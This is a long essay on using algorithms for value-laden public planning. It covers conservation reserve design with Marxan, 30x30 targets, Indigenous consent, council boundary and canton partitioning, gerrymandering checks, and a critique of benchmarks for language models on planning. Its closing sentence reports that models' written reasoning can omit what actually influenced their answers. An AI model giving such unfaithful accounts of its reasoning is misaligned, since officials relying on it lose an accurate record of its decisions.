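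The minister put the plan before Parliament in December 2003. Nobody moved to reject it, and it took effect in July 2004. The exercise had taken four years and cost an estimated A$12 million. Day concludes that tools such as Marxan rarely produce the final plan, because planners inevitably change the result to account for social values and political compromises. The Authority could perhaps have saved a year or more by adopting Marxan's network unchanged, but it would then have closed some of the coast's favourite fishing grounds without knowing it.

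### Maps of the whole world

Planners on the reef could hold information sessions in about 90 towns and villages and ask people what the data had missed, but researchers who rank places across the whole planet can't. Wyborn and Evans found more than 150 papers published since 2000 that mapped or ranked conservation priorities worldwide. They credit the early maps with raising a lot of money and redirecting the work of international organisations, but they think producing so many more has become counterproductive.

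Wyborn and Evans object that researchers have to put everything into the same format to map the whole world, which leaves out knowledge that doesn't fit into a layer of data, especially Indigenous and local knowledge. The maps look neutral, although their makers chose what to measure and mostly work at Western institutions. Wyborn and Evans also object to the "technocratic" idea behind many of the maps, that officials will make better decisions once scientists give them better information. In practice, few national climate or biodiversity strategies use maps at all, and conservation spending often differs greatly from the priorities on global maps.

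These two complaints partly conflict. If hardly anyone uses the maps, they can't be overriding local people very often. Wyborn and Evans could answer that the maps do harm earlier, by attracting research money and journal space that local studies would otherwise get. That is plausible, but an increase in global maps doesn't prove that local research has shrunk, and Wyborn and Evans say only that it may be crowded out.

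The high seas, the roughly two-thirds of the ocean beyond any country's control, show how much an algorithm's results depend on whose gains and losses it counts. Chapman, Oestreich and colleagues discuss this in *Promoting equity in the use of algorithms for high seas conservation*, which they wrote while governments were negotiating the treaty on protecting these waters that they adopted in 2023. Algorithms for the high seas have typically tried to protect wildlife with as little disruption as possible to fishing there, most of which is done by companies from a few rich or powerful countries. Fish also swim between the high seas and the coastal waters of poorer countries, where people may depend on them for food, but the algorithms don't count those people's gains and losses.

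Changing the formula may not be enough to fix this. For instance, a program could aim to increase the amount of fish that reaches coastal waters, and any increase would count as success. Chapman and colleagues warn that the extra fish might only make exported seafood cheaper for middle-class customers in North America and Asia, instead of feeding coastal communities.

They want planners to keep using the algorithms, because the trouble lies in the values and the data, not the calculation. They would involve coastal and Indigenous communities in setting the objectives, and they would check many near-optimal plans for fairness instead of just taking the best one. For example, suppose the cheapest plan costs fishing ports 100 in total, of which 60 falls on one small port. Another plan costs 103, and no port loses more than 20. Planners who see only the cheapest plan would miss the fairer one,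 and if they see both, somebody still has to decide whether the fairer split is worth the extra 3.

### Data justice

In *Data justice and biodiversity conservation*, Rose Pritchard and colleagues turn complaints like these into questions for conservation teams. A team can ask what its data show and hide, who controls them, who can access and benefit from them, how analysts process and use them, and what happens to people and wildlife as a result.

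Critics of a world atlas of forest restoration opportunities, for example, argued that it had misrepresented tropical grasslands as places that needed trees. Planting trees on an ancient grassland destroys both the grassland and its grazing. The people who live there would find the mistake hard to correct, because disputes over such analyses take place mainly in the letters and comments pages of academic journals.

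Better data would have helped the grasslands, but being mapped isn't always an advantage. If researchers record a community's houses, herds and hunting trips, officials can use the same data to monitor the community. Publishing the location of a rare species can lead poachers to it. *Data justice and biodiversity conservation* therefore gives control of data as much attention as accuracy. A state can use a drone to police a forest's inhabitants, but the inhabitants can also use one to support a land claim. Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty conclude that Indigenous groups should control data about their own people and lands.

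### What local choice can miss

A large group of researchers, including Stephen Polasky and Andy Purvis, answered Wyborn and Evans in *Conservation needs to integrate knowledge across scales*. They agree that conservation has to be rooted locally to be fair and effective, but call the choice between local and global knowledge a false dichotomy.

They have a good case, because a species that is rare in one district may be common elsewhere. A district might have an orchid that grows on every hillside there and nowhere else in the world, and a single pair of herons of a kind that is common across the continent. If residents protect whatever is rare in the district, they will protect the herons. They would need information from outside the district to know that the orchid matters more to the survival of species. People also tend to care most about places they can reach and know well, so a remote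 cliff or a patch of deep seabed may have no local defenders.

In 2009 Salit Kark and colleagues estimated that Mediterranean countries could protect vertebrates for 45% less by planning together instead of separately. But the saving depends on countries transferring money to one another, because the efficient plan protects more land in some countries than in others. A country with a large share of the protected land could reasonably ask who will pay its farmers. Kark's calculation is useful to negotiators because it shows there would be a surplus, but they would have to agree on how to share it.

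An algorithm told to keep costs down also tends to protect land and sea that nobody else wants, because those places are cheap. Supporters of global calculation usually attribute this weakness to politicians, and governments left to themselves do often choose such places. Targets for each habitat type limit the problem by requiring some protection in every habitat, but the program will still favor the cheapest areas within each one.

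Wyborn and Evans would build up the global picture from local studies, rather than leave everything to each village. They point to an online atlas of environmental conflicts that compiles what local people know. This approach would give communities more say over how they appear, but the atlas will have gaps wherever nobody has time to contribute. Someone still has to fly surveys or send ships to collect data on orchids and the deep seabed.

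### What the 30% target leaves open

In December 2022, governments meeting in Montréal agreed to conserve at least 30% of the world's land and inland waters and at least 30% of its seas by 2030. The goal, often called 30×30, replaced 2020 targets of 17% for land and inland waters and 10% for the sea. By 2024, protected and conserved areas covered 17.6% of land and inland waters and 8.4% of the sea, according to the United Nations' *Protected Planet Report*.

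Ecologists can give good reasons for protecting much more than the world does now, but none of them makes 30% the correct figure. Some species would survive with less, others need nearly all the habitat they have left, and some scientists had called for protecting half the planet. Negotiators chose a figure that was ambitious and that nearly 200 governments could accept. It still deserves to be taken seriously, because a simple number is easy to remember and check, and negotiators who held out for a scientifically exact one might have ended up with nothing. But a program that takes 30% as its input is working from a political compromise.

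The settlement also left most of the practical questions for later. Governments agreed to favour areas of particular importance for biodiversity, but they set the 30% target for the world as a whole and did not divide it among countries or specify how strict the protection should be. All 344,400 km² of the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park is a protected area, for example, but only about a third is closed to fishing. A government could count the whole park or only that third towards its progress.

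An area target can also reward protection that changes little or nothing. *The mismeasure of conservation* (2021) argues that the purpose of a protected area is its impact, meaning the loss it prevents and the recovery it brings about compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose 100 km² of remote desert would lose 1 km² of habitat over the next decade without protection, and 100 km² of forest near a growing city would lose 40 km². If protection works perfectly, the forest reserve saves 40 times as much habitat, but each reserve adds 100 km² toward the target. The desert will be much easier to protect, so a government rushing to meet the target has a strong incentive to start there.

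Predicting impact in this way is feasible, according to *The mismeasure of conservation*, and software is well suited to it. It requires a forecast of what would happen without protection, which analysts can later check against similar unprotected places. Even a perfect forecast would not settle who should bear the burden of protection, because somebody usually wants to use the land that is under pressure.

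Much of that burden could fall on Indigenous peoples and local communities. The 2022 agreement requires governments to respect their rights, and it counts "other effective area-based conservation measures" alongside formal protected areas. A sacred forest could qualify, for instance, if its guardians' customs protect its wildlife. *Avoiding an impending collision in international conservation* welcomes this but warns that the results will depend heavily on how officials interpret the categories. If they create new areas by excluding people, 30×30 could repeat the injustices of colonial conservation.

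### Consent

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples prohibits forcibly removing Indigenous peoples from their land. It also calls on states to seek their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect that land. The declaration is not a binding treaty, but courts have reached similar conclusions under treaties that are. In 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Kenya had violated the rights of the Ogiek by evicting them from the Mau Forest, where they have long lived by hunting and gathering. Kenya argued that it was protecting the forest, but the court found no evidence that the Ogiek were the main cause of its decline.

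Even if a conservation map had been right about the value of the Mau Forest, Kenya would have had no right to clear the people out. An algorithm must therefore treat consent as a condition, not as a penalty that other gains can outweigh, such as one for disturbing a sacred site. Analysts can exclude the area from every plan until the community agrees, and report which species the rest of the map can't cover. This shows everyone what is at stake without deciding whether the area should be protected.

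Once a ministry has published an "optimal" network that includes a community's land, anyone there who refuses looks like an obstacle to saving wildlife. Asking for consent before publication avoids some of that pressure. Chapman and colleagues say that researchers should likewise use Indigenous knowledge only with the agreement and continued involvement of the people it comes from. They describe how the Inuit Circumpolar Council pressed for a part in managing fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean. Some Arctic states put Indigenous representatives in their delegations, and the resulting agreement provides for the use of Indigenous knowledge, but it remains unclear how much that knowledge affects decisions.

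Requiring consent need not mean less conservation. Indigenous Protected Areas, which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities dedicate voluntarily, make up around half of Australia's national reserve system. But it can be hard to tell who may consent for a community, especially when its members disagree or two groups claim the same land. Other local people usually have a right to be heard but not to refuse. On the Great Barrier Reef, recreational fishers could object to a closure but couldn't veto it, and the plan provided separately for traditional hunting and fishing. Only 24 of the 21,374 submissions on the draft plan came from Indigenous organisations, so these organisations would have had almost no influence if the Authority had decided by counting submissions.

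### Interests that nobody at the table shares

Everyone with a right to be consulted might agree to a plan that wipes out a frog species. People who think animals matter only for their use to humans could accept this if the frog has no use. Many others would say something had gone wrong, even though everyone consulted had agreed.

Pooley (2025), in *Beyond polarization for coexistence with biodiversity*, argues that people who live with wildlife should help decide how to do so. He is replying to Bruskotter and colleagues, who had objected that he cared too much about fair procedures and too little about fair outcomes. As he reports their position, decisions about wildlife should also take into account animals and future generations, who can't speak for themselves. Pooley answers that nobody has proposed a democratic way to choose who would speak for them. He suspects that conservation scientists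 would end up with the final say.

His worry is reasonable, but it counts against self-appointed advocates more than against the interests they claim to represent. A baby can't choose a guardian either, and courts appoint one anyway. New Zealand has tried something similar for the Whanganui River. Its parliament made the river a legal person in 2017, after a settlement with the Māori of the river. Two people speak for it, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the government.

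Local people don't always side against the animals, either. In parts of East Timor, Pooley writes, villagers may have spiritual reasons for not wanting the authorities to kill a crocodile that has killed someone, although killing it is the standard response elsewhere. He also doesn't think local wishes settle everything. He has campaigned for years against illegal farming in a South African game reserve and wants the government to step in, provided it also starts mediated talks with nearby communities.

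Conservation algorithms already represent non-human nature to a modest degree through their targets. The muddy inshore lagoon of the Great Barrier Reef has a rich variety of sponges, which probably few of the 31,564 submissions mentioned. Their bioregion still got its 20%, because the minimum applied whether or not anyone spoke up. A minimum like this protects kinds of habitat and species, so it does little for someone who cares about the suffering of individual animals. It also covers only what scientists have surveyed. Within those limits, software is well suited to checking that negotiators haven't traded the minimum away one fishing ground at a time. Software can't determine how high the minimum should be, because that depends on how much fishing people ought to give up to protect the sponges.

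## Can an algorithm draw municipal boundaries?

A conservation plan can leave most land undesignated, but a map of municipalities has to assign every street to one of them. Moving a boundary to give one town a shopping centre takes it away from a neighbouring town. Governments could have an algorithm draw the boundaries, partly because the politicians who usually draw them have so much to gain from the result.

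### What a boundary distributes

England's government is redrawing many council boundaries. In many counties, two layers of councils share the work. According to The Week's *The great local government shake-up*, county councils run services such as education, roads and social care, while the smaller district councils handle refuse, council housing and local planning. The government wants to replace both layers with "unitary" councils that run all these services.

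Most obviously, a boundary distributes money. According to the Haslemere Herald's *Local government reorganisation judicial review launched in Hampshire*, the county council's leader complained that the chosen map took development sites and business rates (a tax on commercial property) away from the planned Mid Hampshire council and left it with an older, more rural population that costs more to serve. Areas that merge also have to align their tax bills, which a finance director quoted in LocalGov's *Reorganisation* called a lose-lose problem. Raising the lower bill angers the people who pay it, and cutting the higher one leaves less for services.

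A boundary also settles who controls land. If a city absorbs the villages around it, the villagers become a minority among the voters who choose the planning committee, and the fields between them and the city may be easier to build on, which might help people who need homes. *Expanded cities the winners in reorganisation plans* (Eichler, 2026) reported that ministers had backed larger city councils across the country. The housing ministry promised to protect city status after some places raised concerns about their identity, according to MHCLG's *Local Government Reorganisation moves forward in five counties* (2026).

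### How a program draws the map

A regionalisation algorithm groups small areas into connected larger ones according to stated criteria. *Memetic algorithms for Spatial Partitioning problems*, by Biswas, Chen and colleagues, describes the usual first step of turning the map into a network. Each small area becomes a node, and a link joins two nodes if their areas share a border. A contiguity constraint then requires each larger area to be in one piece, so that any two of its nodes are connected by a path of links that stays inside it. The program also needs a way to score maps and a way to search for one that scores well.

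Suppose six districts of equal population lie in two rows, with A, B and C in the north and D, E and F directly south of them. A government wants to group them into two councils of three districts each. There are ten ways to do this, but only three keep both councils in one piece. Local taxes raise £900 per resident in A, £700 in B, £500 in C, £200 in D, £300 in E and £1,000 in F. One party has 60% support in each northern district and 40% in each southern one.

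| Councils | Commuters who cross the new boundary | Gap between the councils in tax per resident | Largest gap in party support within a council |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC and DEF | 11,000 | £200 | **0 points** |
| ABD and CEF | 8,000 | **£0** | 20 points |
| ADE and BCF | **4,000** | £267 | 20 points |

Each of the three maps is best on a different criterion. A rule favouring compact councils would not decide between them, because all three boundaries separate the same number of neighbouring districts. The government has to decide whether the councils should match the area where people live and work, share the tax base equally or put like-minded voters together.

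The number of possible maps, as with nature reserves, soon becomes too large to check them all. Becker and Solomon, in *Redistricting algorithms*, report that there are 10 ways to divide a three-by-three grid into three connected parts of equal size, and more than 706 trillion ways to divide a nine-by-nine grid into nine. Iowa builds its four congressional districts from 99 whole counties, which allows roughly a trillion trillion maps. Most versions of the problem are "NP-hard", meaning that no known method always finds the best answer in a reasonable time as the map grows. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

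Programs therefore usually look for a good map, not necessarily the best one. A common method starts with any valid map, moves one area across a boundary, and keeps the change if the score improves. Simulated annealing, the method Marxan uses, is a variant of this. Becker and Solomon tried three such methods on Iowa to find the map that separated the fewest pairs of neighbouring counties. None found the best map in short runs. An exact solver found it, with 29 separated pairs, but they say the solver would not have finished on the much smaller units from which most states build their districts.

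A council will work just as well if the algorithm misses the exact optimum and makes its boundary 2% longer than necessary. But many very different maps may score almost the same, so somebody who wants a particular result can choose a map that produces it.

### Five cantons from five elections

Israel held five parliamentary elections between April 2019 and November 2022, and people there have talked about splitting the country into politically like-minded "cantons". In *Partitioning Israeli Municipalities into Politically Homogeneous Cantons*, Elmakais and Glickman (2026) used the election results to map what such cantons might look like. They present the maps as a description of voting, not a proposal. The first version of the paper covered 229 municipalities, and the October 2026 revision covers 255.

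They had to choose how to describe each municipality's votes, how to measure the difference between two municipalities, which algorithm to use and how many cantons to draw. They tried four descriptions, including the average shares of five party blocs and the separate shares of every party that won seats. They combined these with three measures of difference, four algorithms and six options for the number of cantons, ranging from 3 to 20, which gave 264 workable combinations.

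One of the algorithms, simulated annealing, searched for the map with the lowest cost:

cost = 0.4 × political variation within cantons + 0.4 × inequality in voter numbers + 0.2 × share of links cut

The weights are easy to find and dispute, but they had no effect on the map that Elmakais and Glickman chose as their main result. That map came from the Louvain method, which groups nodes that have unusually strong links to one another and isn't designed to equalise voter numbers.

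| Canton in the main map | Municipalities | Largest blocs, by average vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Tel Aviv area | 52 | Right 41%, centre 39% |
| Jerusalem and the south | 61 | Right 53%, Haredi (strictly Orthodox) 22% |
| North | 75 | Right 45%, centre 31% |
| Arab towns | 60 | Arab-majority parties 90% |
| Haredi cities | 7 | Haredi 90% |

Only the last two are close to politically uniform. Changing the algorithm changes the map a good deal. With the same description of votes, the same measure of difference and five cantons, simulated annealing made voter numbers much more equal but grouped similar municipalities less well. Its map averaged −0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a higher score means that municipalities resemble their own canton more than the nearest alternative. The main map scored 0.14, which is also weak.

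The number of cantons also matters. One combination with three cantons scored 0.987, but it described votes differently from the five-canton map, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Elmakais and Glickman compared the two maps on four criteria, and each map did better on two. They chose five cantons because three were too coarse to show the political differences among Jewish voters. A sixth would have divided the Arab towns between two cantons and moved eight towns from the Jerusalem canton to the Tel Aviv one.

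The description of votes made a difference too. Bloc shares gave the cleanest groups with some algorithms, but very unequal cantons with simulated annealing.

Adding municipalities also changed cantons that had seemed settled. The revision added 23 Israeli local authorities in the West Bank, which the paper calls by its official Israeli name, Judea and Samaria. Three of them are Haredi cities, and once they were included, the Haredi cities formed their own canton. Because the number of cantons stayed at five, the two Arab cantons of the first version merged. The map excludes Palestinian areas of the West Bank because their residents don't vote in Israeli elections. That makes sense in a study of votes, but a government that used the same data to divide territory would leave out many of the people affected.

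The definition of "connected" was also flexible. The network started with 569 links between municipalities that border each other or nearly do. The program then added links between politically similar places, including any two where the same bloc had more than 70% of the vote, bringing the total to 2,490. As a result, no two of the seven Haredi cities share a border, and only the northern canton is a single piece on the map.

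The main map is fairly stable over time. When Elmakais and Glickman ran the same method on each election separately, 219 of the 255 municipalities stayed in the same canton every time. In the November 2022 map, which differed most, the Haredi cities joined the Tel Aviv canton and 28 municipalities on or near the southern coastal plain formed a new one. The researchers also drew cantons from the first four elections, and voting in these cantons still differed strongly in the fifth. They note that this shows voting habits persist, not that these boundaries are better than others.

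The study's objective, political homogeneity, is a contested value. Supporters could say that people who agree about the Sabbath or schooling should be able to live under rules they like. Opponents could reply that local minorities would almost never win, that politicians would have little reason to seek votes from the other side, and that rich cantons could stop sharing taxes with poor ones. People who draw electoral districts often want the opposite, a mix of voters that keeps elections competitive. A programmer could aim for that mix by reversing the sign of the first term in the formula the algorithm minimizes. The maps are also based only on votes, so they don't reflect where people work or which hospital they use.

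### When mayors drew the map

Portugal provides the best case for formal rules. The country promised to reduce its number of local bodies as a condition of its 2011 bailout. The central government tried to set criteria for merging *freguesias*, small units within municipalities, roughly like parishes, but local politicians refused. *When mayors hold the pencil* (Rodrigues, Meza and Navarro) reports that the government then kept only targets, to cut urban units by 50–55% and rural ones by 25–35%, and let mayors propose the mergers. The number of freguesias fell from 4,269 to 3,092 across 278 municipalities.

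The mayors had a lot to gain from the choice of mergers. The president of each freguesia has a vote in the municipal assembly, which approves the mayor's budget, and often campaigns for the mayor. A mayor could merge two hostile freguesias into one, which removed a hostile vote, or fold a hostile one into a larger friendly neighbour. Drawing boundaries for political advantage is called gerrymandering.

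*Gerrymandering to survive* (2025), the three researchers' full study, applies the 2009 election results, which were available to the mayors, to the new map. In 51% of municipalities, the mayor's side had more freguesias than before, even though the reform was meant to reduce the number of freguesias. The odds of such a gain were more than nine times as high where the mayor lacked a majority of friendly freguesias but controlled the elected seats in the assembly, and about four times as high where the mayor lacked both. For a mayor who would otherwise have a 20% chance of gaining, those increases would raise the chance to about 69% in the first case and 50% in the second.

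Some of this may be arithmetic, because the more freguesias a mayor's allies already run, the fewer are left to gain. But that doesn't easily explain why mayors who had to negotiate with the opposition gained less often than those who didn't. Rodrigues and colleagues think opposition parties refused to approve maps that helped only the mayor, which seems plausible.

They conclude that effective opposition was the only thing that reliably restrained mayors, "not a rule about compactness". But Portugal never tried a strict rule for choosing which freguesias to merge. Its targets limited how many survived and let mayors choose which ones. A published formula would have taken most of that choice away from mayors, though it would have given some of it to whoever wrote the formula. It would not have made the mergers harmless, either. Rodrigues and Tavares (2020) found that the reform reduced turnout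 much more in merged freguesias than in unmerged ones.

Mexico has come closer to testing formal rules, though for electoral districts. Since 1996 an independent board has used an algorithm to draw the first version of the map. Political parties can propose alternatives in two rounds, and a technical committee compares them using an explicit score. Trelles, Altman and colleagues counted 522 party proposals in 2013 and 463 in 2017, and found that they barely affected who won seats (*How does redistricting matter?*, 2022). In the 2018 election, for instance, the right-wing PAN won 54 of the 300 districts and would have won 52 on the algorithm's original map.

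Trelles and colleagues credit the stable results to the drawing rules, population shifts and voters' preferences. The parties still used their influence. They made their proposals behind closed doors, and the board never adopted the 2013 map. The board's former president told the researchers that PAN had expected to lose seats and had negotiated a delay, so the 2015 election used boundaries from 2004.

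### Comparing a map with thousands of others

An algorithm can also check a map that people have drawn. In American disputes over electoral districts, experts use a computer to generate an ensemble, a large collection of maps drawn to follow the legal rules without regard to party. They apply past votes to these maps and to the proposed one, then check whether the proposed map gives an unusual result. Suppose a state has ten seats, and party X wins five or six of them on 9,700 of the 10,000 maps in the ensemble and eight on only 12. If the legislature proposes a map that gives X eight seats, the legal rules and where voters live probably don't explain that result.

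Comparing a proposed map with many neutral ones gives better evidence of manipulation than an odd-looking boundary, which may follow a river. It also accounts for geography, since a party whose voters crowd into cities may win few seats even on a neutral map. But it can't show that a typical map is fair. If nearly every map gives a third of the voters no seats, a proposed map that does the same will look normal.

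The result also depends on how the computer draws its maps. Becker and Solomon point out that more than 99.999% of the balanced, connected maps in a full-sized problem are so wildly shaped that nobody would consider them. Experts therefore use methods that favour compact districts, such as merging two neighbouring districts and splitting them again at random. Different methods favour different maps. In one test on a small grid, a method produced the same map 100,000 times. Calling a map an outlier means little unless the experts understand which maps their method tends to draw.

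A politician can abuse these tools too, by rerunning a randomized program until it produces a favourable map and then presenting that map as neutral. Becker and Solomon recommend that experts publish their data, code and procedures. A government could also commit to the rules and a single run before anyone sees the results.

The economist William Vickrey went further in 1961. He wanted electoral districts drawn without human choice, by a mechanical process whose results nobody could predict in detail. That is attractive when the main fear is that someone will favour a party, but it is a poor way to draw municipal boundaries, because a government should find out which councils would lose their tax base before it adopts a map.

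### Where equal population is not the rule

Ensembles work best when the law defines fairly precisely which maps are allowed. Nearly all constituencies of the British parliament, for example, must have an electorate within 5% of the average. Municipalities have no such rule, and the 2026 plan for Hampshire left the Isle of Wight, with about 140,000 people, as its own council alongside much larger ones. Most people would think that sensible for an island.

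When the Local Government Boundary Commission for England draws the wards that elect councillors, the law requires it to aim for equal numbers of voters per councillor, to reflect the identities and interests of local communities, and to secure effective and convenient local government. A program can calculate the number of voters per councillor. It can help with the other two criteria if someone supplies bus routes or residents' own maps of their neighbourhoods, but people will disagree about which ties matter. When the commission reviews a council's outer boundary, only those two vaguer criteria apply.

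An ensemble of possible council maps would therefore depend heavily on its author's choices. The government started from a guideline of 500,000 residents per council, but in March 2026 it generally chose smaller ones, according to techUK's *Government announces initial LGR decisions*. A map of five councils might look extreme among maps that follow the guideline but ordinary among maps that allow councils of 300,000. The choice of building blocks matters just as much. Norfolk's seven districts can form three groups in only 301 ways, and many of those include a group whose districts are not connected. But ministers planned to expand Norwich by taking 35 parishes from two neighbouring districts, and once parishes can move separately, there are too many possible maps to list.

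Analysts would also have more results to compare, because electoral districts mainly affect who wins seats, while councils differ in tax income, care costs, commuting and much else. If analysts test a map drawn without manipulation on 20 unrelated measures and flag any result in the most extreme 5%, they have a 64% chance of flagging at least one. They would therefore have to state their chosen measures in advance. An unusual result might also be deliberate without being evidence of cheating. For example, a government that wanted to share out a rich city's taxes would choose a map with an unusually small gap in tax income between councils.

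An ensemble could still be very useful for a narrow question, such as whether a mayor's map was drawn for political advantage. In Portugal, analysts could have generated many mergers of freguesias (civil parishes) that met the same targets, then counted the freguesias friendly to the mayor in each. A mayor whose map had more of them than 99% of the alternatives would have needed to justify it.

A similar check would have helped in England, where councils submitted rival proposals and ministers chose between them. *Reed defied officials' advice on DPP reorg plans* (Marinko, 2026) reported that two county councils had criticised ministers for ignoring their officials' advice. In Essex, senior officials had backed the county council's plan for three new councils, but the minister, Steve Reed, chose five (*Plans for local government overhaul on hold after legal advice*, Bangla Mirror, 2026).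 He was entitled to think that smaller councils would be closer to their residents. But the leader of Hampshire's council said that the government had refused to disclose the financial evidence for its choice there, so outsiders could not see what smaller councils would cost.

In September 2026 a new minister, Angela Rayner, withdrew the decisions for Essex, Hampshire, Norfolk and Suffolk after lawyers advised that they might be unlawful. The advice remains confidential. LBC's *Angela Rayner scraps Labour's councils shake-up after legal advice* quotes a Conservative spokesman who called the plans gerrymandering. An ensemble could test whether the chosen maps helped Labour more than other maps of similar size would have, but not whether ministers had followed the law.

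In October the government said it was inclined to go ahead in five areas and would reconsider 15 others. Bevan Brittan's *Local Government Reorganisation Review* (2026) still described the five as provisional in December. Rayner had said she wanted to check the plans against the new administration's priorities as well as the law. The counties had hardly changed since March, so a program with the same data and the same score would have drawn much the same map. If the new ministers want a different map for political reasons, they will have to change the score, and residents could see what had changed if the score were published.

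## How well do current AI systems handle planning judgement?

Marxan, CAPTAIN and the programs that draw boundaries need somebody to give them a score to improve. With a large language model, an official can instead describe a dispute in ordinary words and get back a recommendation with reasons, which looks much more like judgement. If models are bad at this, public bodies have a simple reason not to delegate value-laden decisions to them. But the evidence that they are bad at it is weaker than it looks, and most of it concerns outdated models.

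As recently as 2023, reinforcement learning produced the most striking results in planning. In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Yu Zheng and colleagues trained a program to lay out a neighbourhood's land uses and roads piece by piece, rewarding it on measures such as how easily residents could reach services and green space. Its layouts beat those of human experts on these measures. Finding such layouts was a real achievement, but the team had chosen the measures, so the result doesn't show whether the program could judge what makes a good neighbourhood.

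### An exam for 25 models

Deng and colleagues tested language models on planning knowledge with UPBench, a question set with 405 scenarios in a Chinese and an American version. One main source was the registration exam for Chinese planners, which supplied 2,150 questions. For the American version, the team kept general theories and replaced Chinese institutions with American ones, so the documents a Chinese developer needs became conditional use permits, site plans and building permits. The questions fall into five levels from a scale that teachers use to grade how demanding a task is.

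| Level | What the model has to do | Average score of the 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Pick the true statement | 89.6% |
| Understand | Pick every true statement | 55.3% |
| Apply | Solve a planning problem | 76.2% |
| Analyse | Judge whether a claim is valid | 81.8% |
| Evaluate | Supply a missing technical term | 37.9% |

Deng and colleagues interpret this pattern to mean that models recall facts well and can assemble a plausible analysis from the many similar texts in their training data, but fail where planners rely on precise concepts, local institutions and practical wisdom. They suspect that these weaknesses reflect lasting features of planning, not only the current state of the technology.

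The question formats could explain much of the pattern. If a question lists four statements and one or more may be true, a guess has a 1 in 15 chance of being exactly right, compared with 1 in 2 on a true-or-false question. The smallest model scored 56.8% on the American "Analyse" questions and 8.6% on the American "Understand" questions, which is close to what guessing would score on both. Deng and colleagues report that the pattern persists when they control for expert-rated difficulty, but the experts may not have considered how easy each question is to guess. The levels also overlap. The paper uses nearly the same claim, that towns grow without planning guidance, as an example of "Analyse" in one part and "Apply" in another.

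The "Evaluate" level sounds closest to value judgement, and it has the lowest score, 37.9%. It seems to test vocabulary, although Deng and colleagues write that it most directly tests phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. One of its questions describes a city with several loosely connected centres, and the right answer is "multiple nuclei model". Getting this right depends on knowing the term, which a wise planner might have forgotten and a student could memorise from a glossary. The score is therefore almost no evidence of how models handle conflicts between values.

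### Small models and odd scores

The average is also a poor guide to how well the best AI systems perform. Of the 25 models, 22 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and 18 of those have fewer than ten billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The other three are small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Deng and colleagues had a fair reason for this choice, since a planning office with confidential data may want to run its own model. They acknowledge that the strongest commercial systems would probably score higher. Even among the models they tested, Claude Haiku scored 71.6% on the American "Evaluate" questions and Gemini 82.7%.

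On the Chinese "Evaluate" questions, however, Gemini scored 17.3%. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because it learned mainly from English text. That doesn't easily explain why it scored only 40.7% on the simplest Chinese questions, when the two other commercial models, also American, scored 95% or more and the smallest model tested scored 65.4%. A technical fault, such as answers in a format the scoring software couldn't read, would explain Gemini's result at least as well, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to tell.

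The odd score affects one of the main findings. Deng and colleagues report that American models do 13.6 percentage points better on American questions than on Chinese ones, and conclude that models reflect the institutions of the country whose texts they were trained on. Three of the eight American models account for most of that gap, and the other five do only about 3 points better on the American questions. A planner should still check whether a model gets the local rules right, but this comparison doesn't show that a model's nationality is a good predictor of that.

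The marking is another weak point. A language model marked many of the answers, and the team tried nine versions of its instructions on a sample of 60 scenarios that experts had also marked. Agreement with the experts ranged from 0.38 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means that both put the answers in the same order and 0 means no relationship. This wide range shows that the marks depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. The team kept the best version, but picking the best of nine on a single sample tends to overstate its agreement with the experts. The paper assigns the marking of the top two levels to a panel of five experts, but its appendix also gives automated scores for some of those questions.

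Deng and colleagues also call planning practice the area most resistant to AI. The models averaged 65.6% there, compared with 69.3% in their best area. The team's earlier figures had put planning practice much lower, but most of that gap disappeared when the team checked the data.

### Can an answer key measure a value judgement?

Stronger models and better marking would fix many of these faults, but not all. Examiners can write an answer key only when experts agree on the answer, and well-informed people disagree about value-laden decisions. For example, nobody could write a key for choosing among the ten designs that the Electricity System Operator compared in East Anglia. If examiners marked the design that most planners preferred as correct, they would be measuring agreement with planners, who have no special standing to say how much a view matters to the people who live with it.

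Testers can still check parts of judgement without an answer key. They could swap the names of two villages in a dispute and see whether the recommendation follows the facts or the names. They could also have a model state each side's case and ask people on that side whether it is accurate. A model that fails such tests would be a poor adviser, but passing them wouldn't show that it gives the right weight to each village's claims.

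The most relevant evidence in the UPBench paper is its qualitative reading of the models' answers. In a scenario that set preserving a neighbourhood against affordable housing, models typically listed the considerations and then concluded that the decision should balance everyone's interests. Deng and colleagues call this "wickedness paralysis", after Rittel and Webber's wicked problems, and count it as a failure because a professional planner has to take a position.

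They don't report how often the models hedged, and the hedging may come from training rather than an inability to choose. Developers train models to sound balanced, and users can often get a definite recommendation by insisting. Whether hedging is a fault also depends on what the model is for. A councillor who wants to know what is at stake may learn more from a good list of considerations than from a confident verdict. If the decision should be hers, the model is arguably right not to make it for her.

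### Agents that reason about values

Yang, Li and Biljecki are much more optimistic in *Reasoning Is All You Need for Urban Planning AI* (2025). They contrast programs that learn patterns from past decisions with "reasoning agents", language models that write out intermediate steps, use other software and review one another's work. A program trained on a city's old budgets will tend to repeat any unfair division of money in them. They argue that an agent could apply a principle of equity, recognise that the old division violates it, and explain why.

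In a position paper, Yang and colleagues compare reasoning agents with another approach on nine planning tasks. They give reasoning agents full marks on every task, including deliberating on which values should come first. These ratings are their own judgement, as the paper reports no experiment and they didn't test an agent on a real planning dispute.

Yang and colleagues' claim about rules is stronger than their claim about values. They would have conventional software check every plan against the zoning code. Such software can guarantee that a plan breaks no rule, provided somebody has correctly translated the rules into software. But they list ambiguous and conflicting regulations among the problems researchers still have to solve.

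The values enter through a formula. Among the plans that satisfy every rule, the agent looks for the plan p with the highest

score = Σ wᵢ × oᵢ(p)

Each o measures how well the plan does on one objective, such as equity or liveability, and stakeholders supply the weights w, so the agent doesn't work out for itself how much equity matters. Because the formula is a weighted sum, it can rule out a compromise like plan Q whatever weights people choose. The procedure has a "Resolve" step for when stakeholders still disagree after reviewing the agent's top-ranked plan, but the paper doesn't specify how the agent should resolve the disagreement.

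One advantage of written reasoning over a bare score is that a reader can spot a false premise in it. But researchers have repeatedly found that a model's written steps can omit what influenced its answer, so officials shouldn't treat those steps as a reliable record of how it reached a recommendation.

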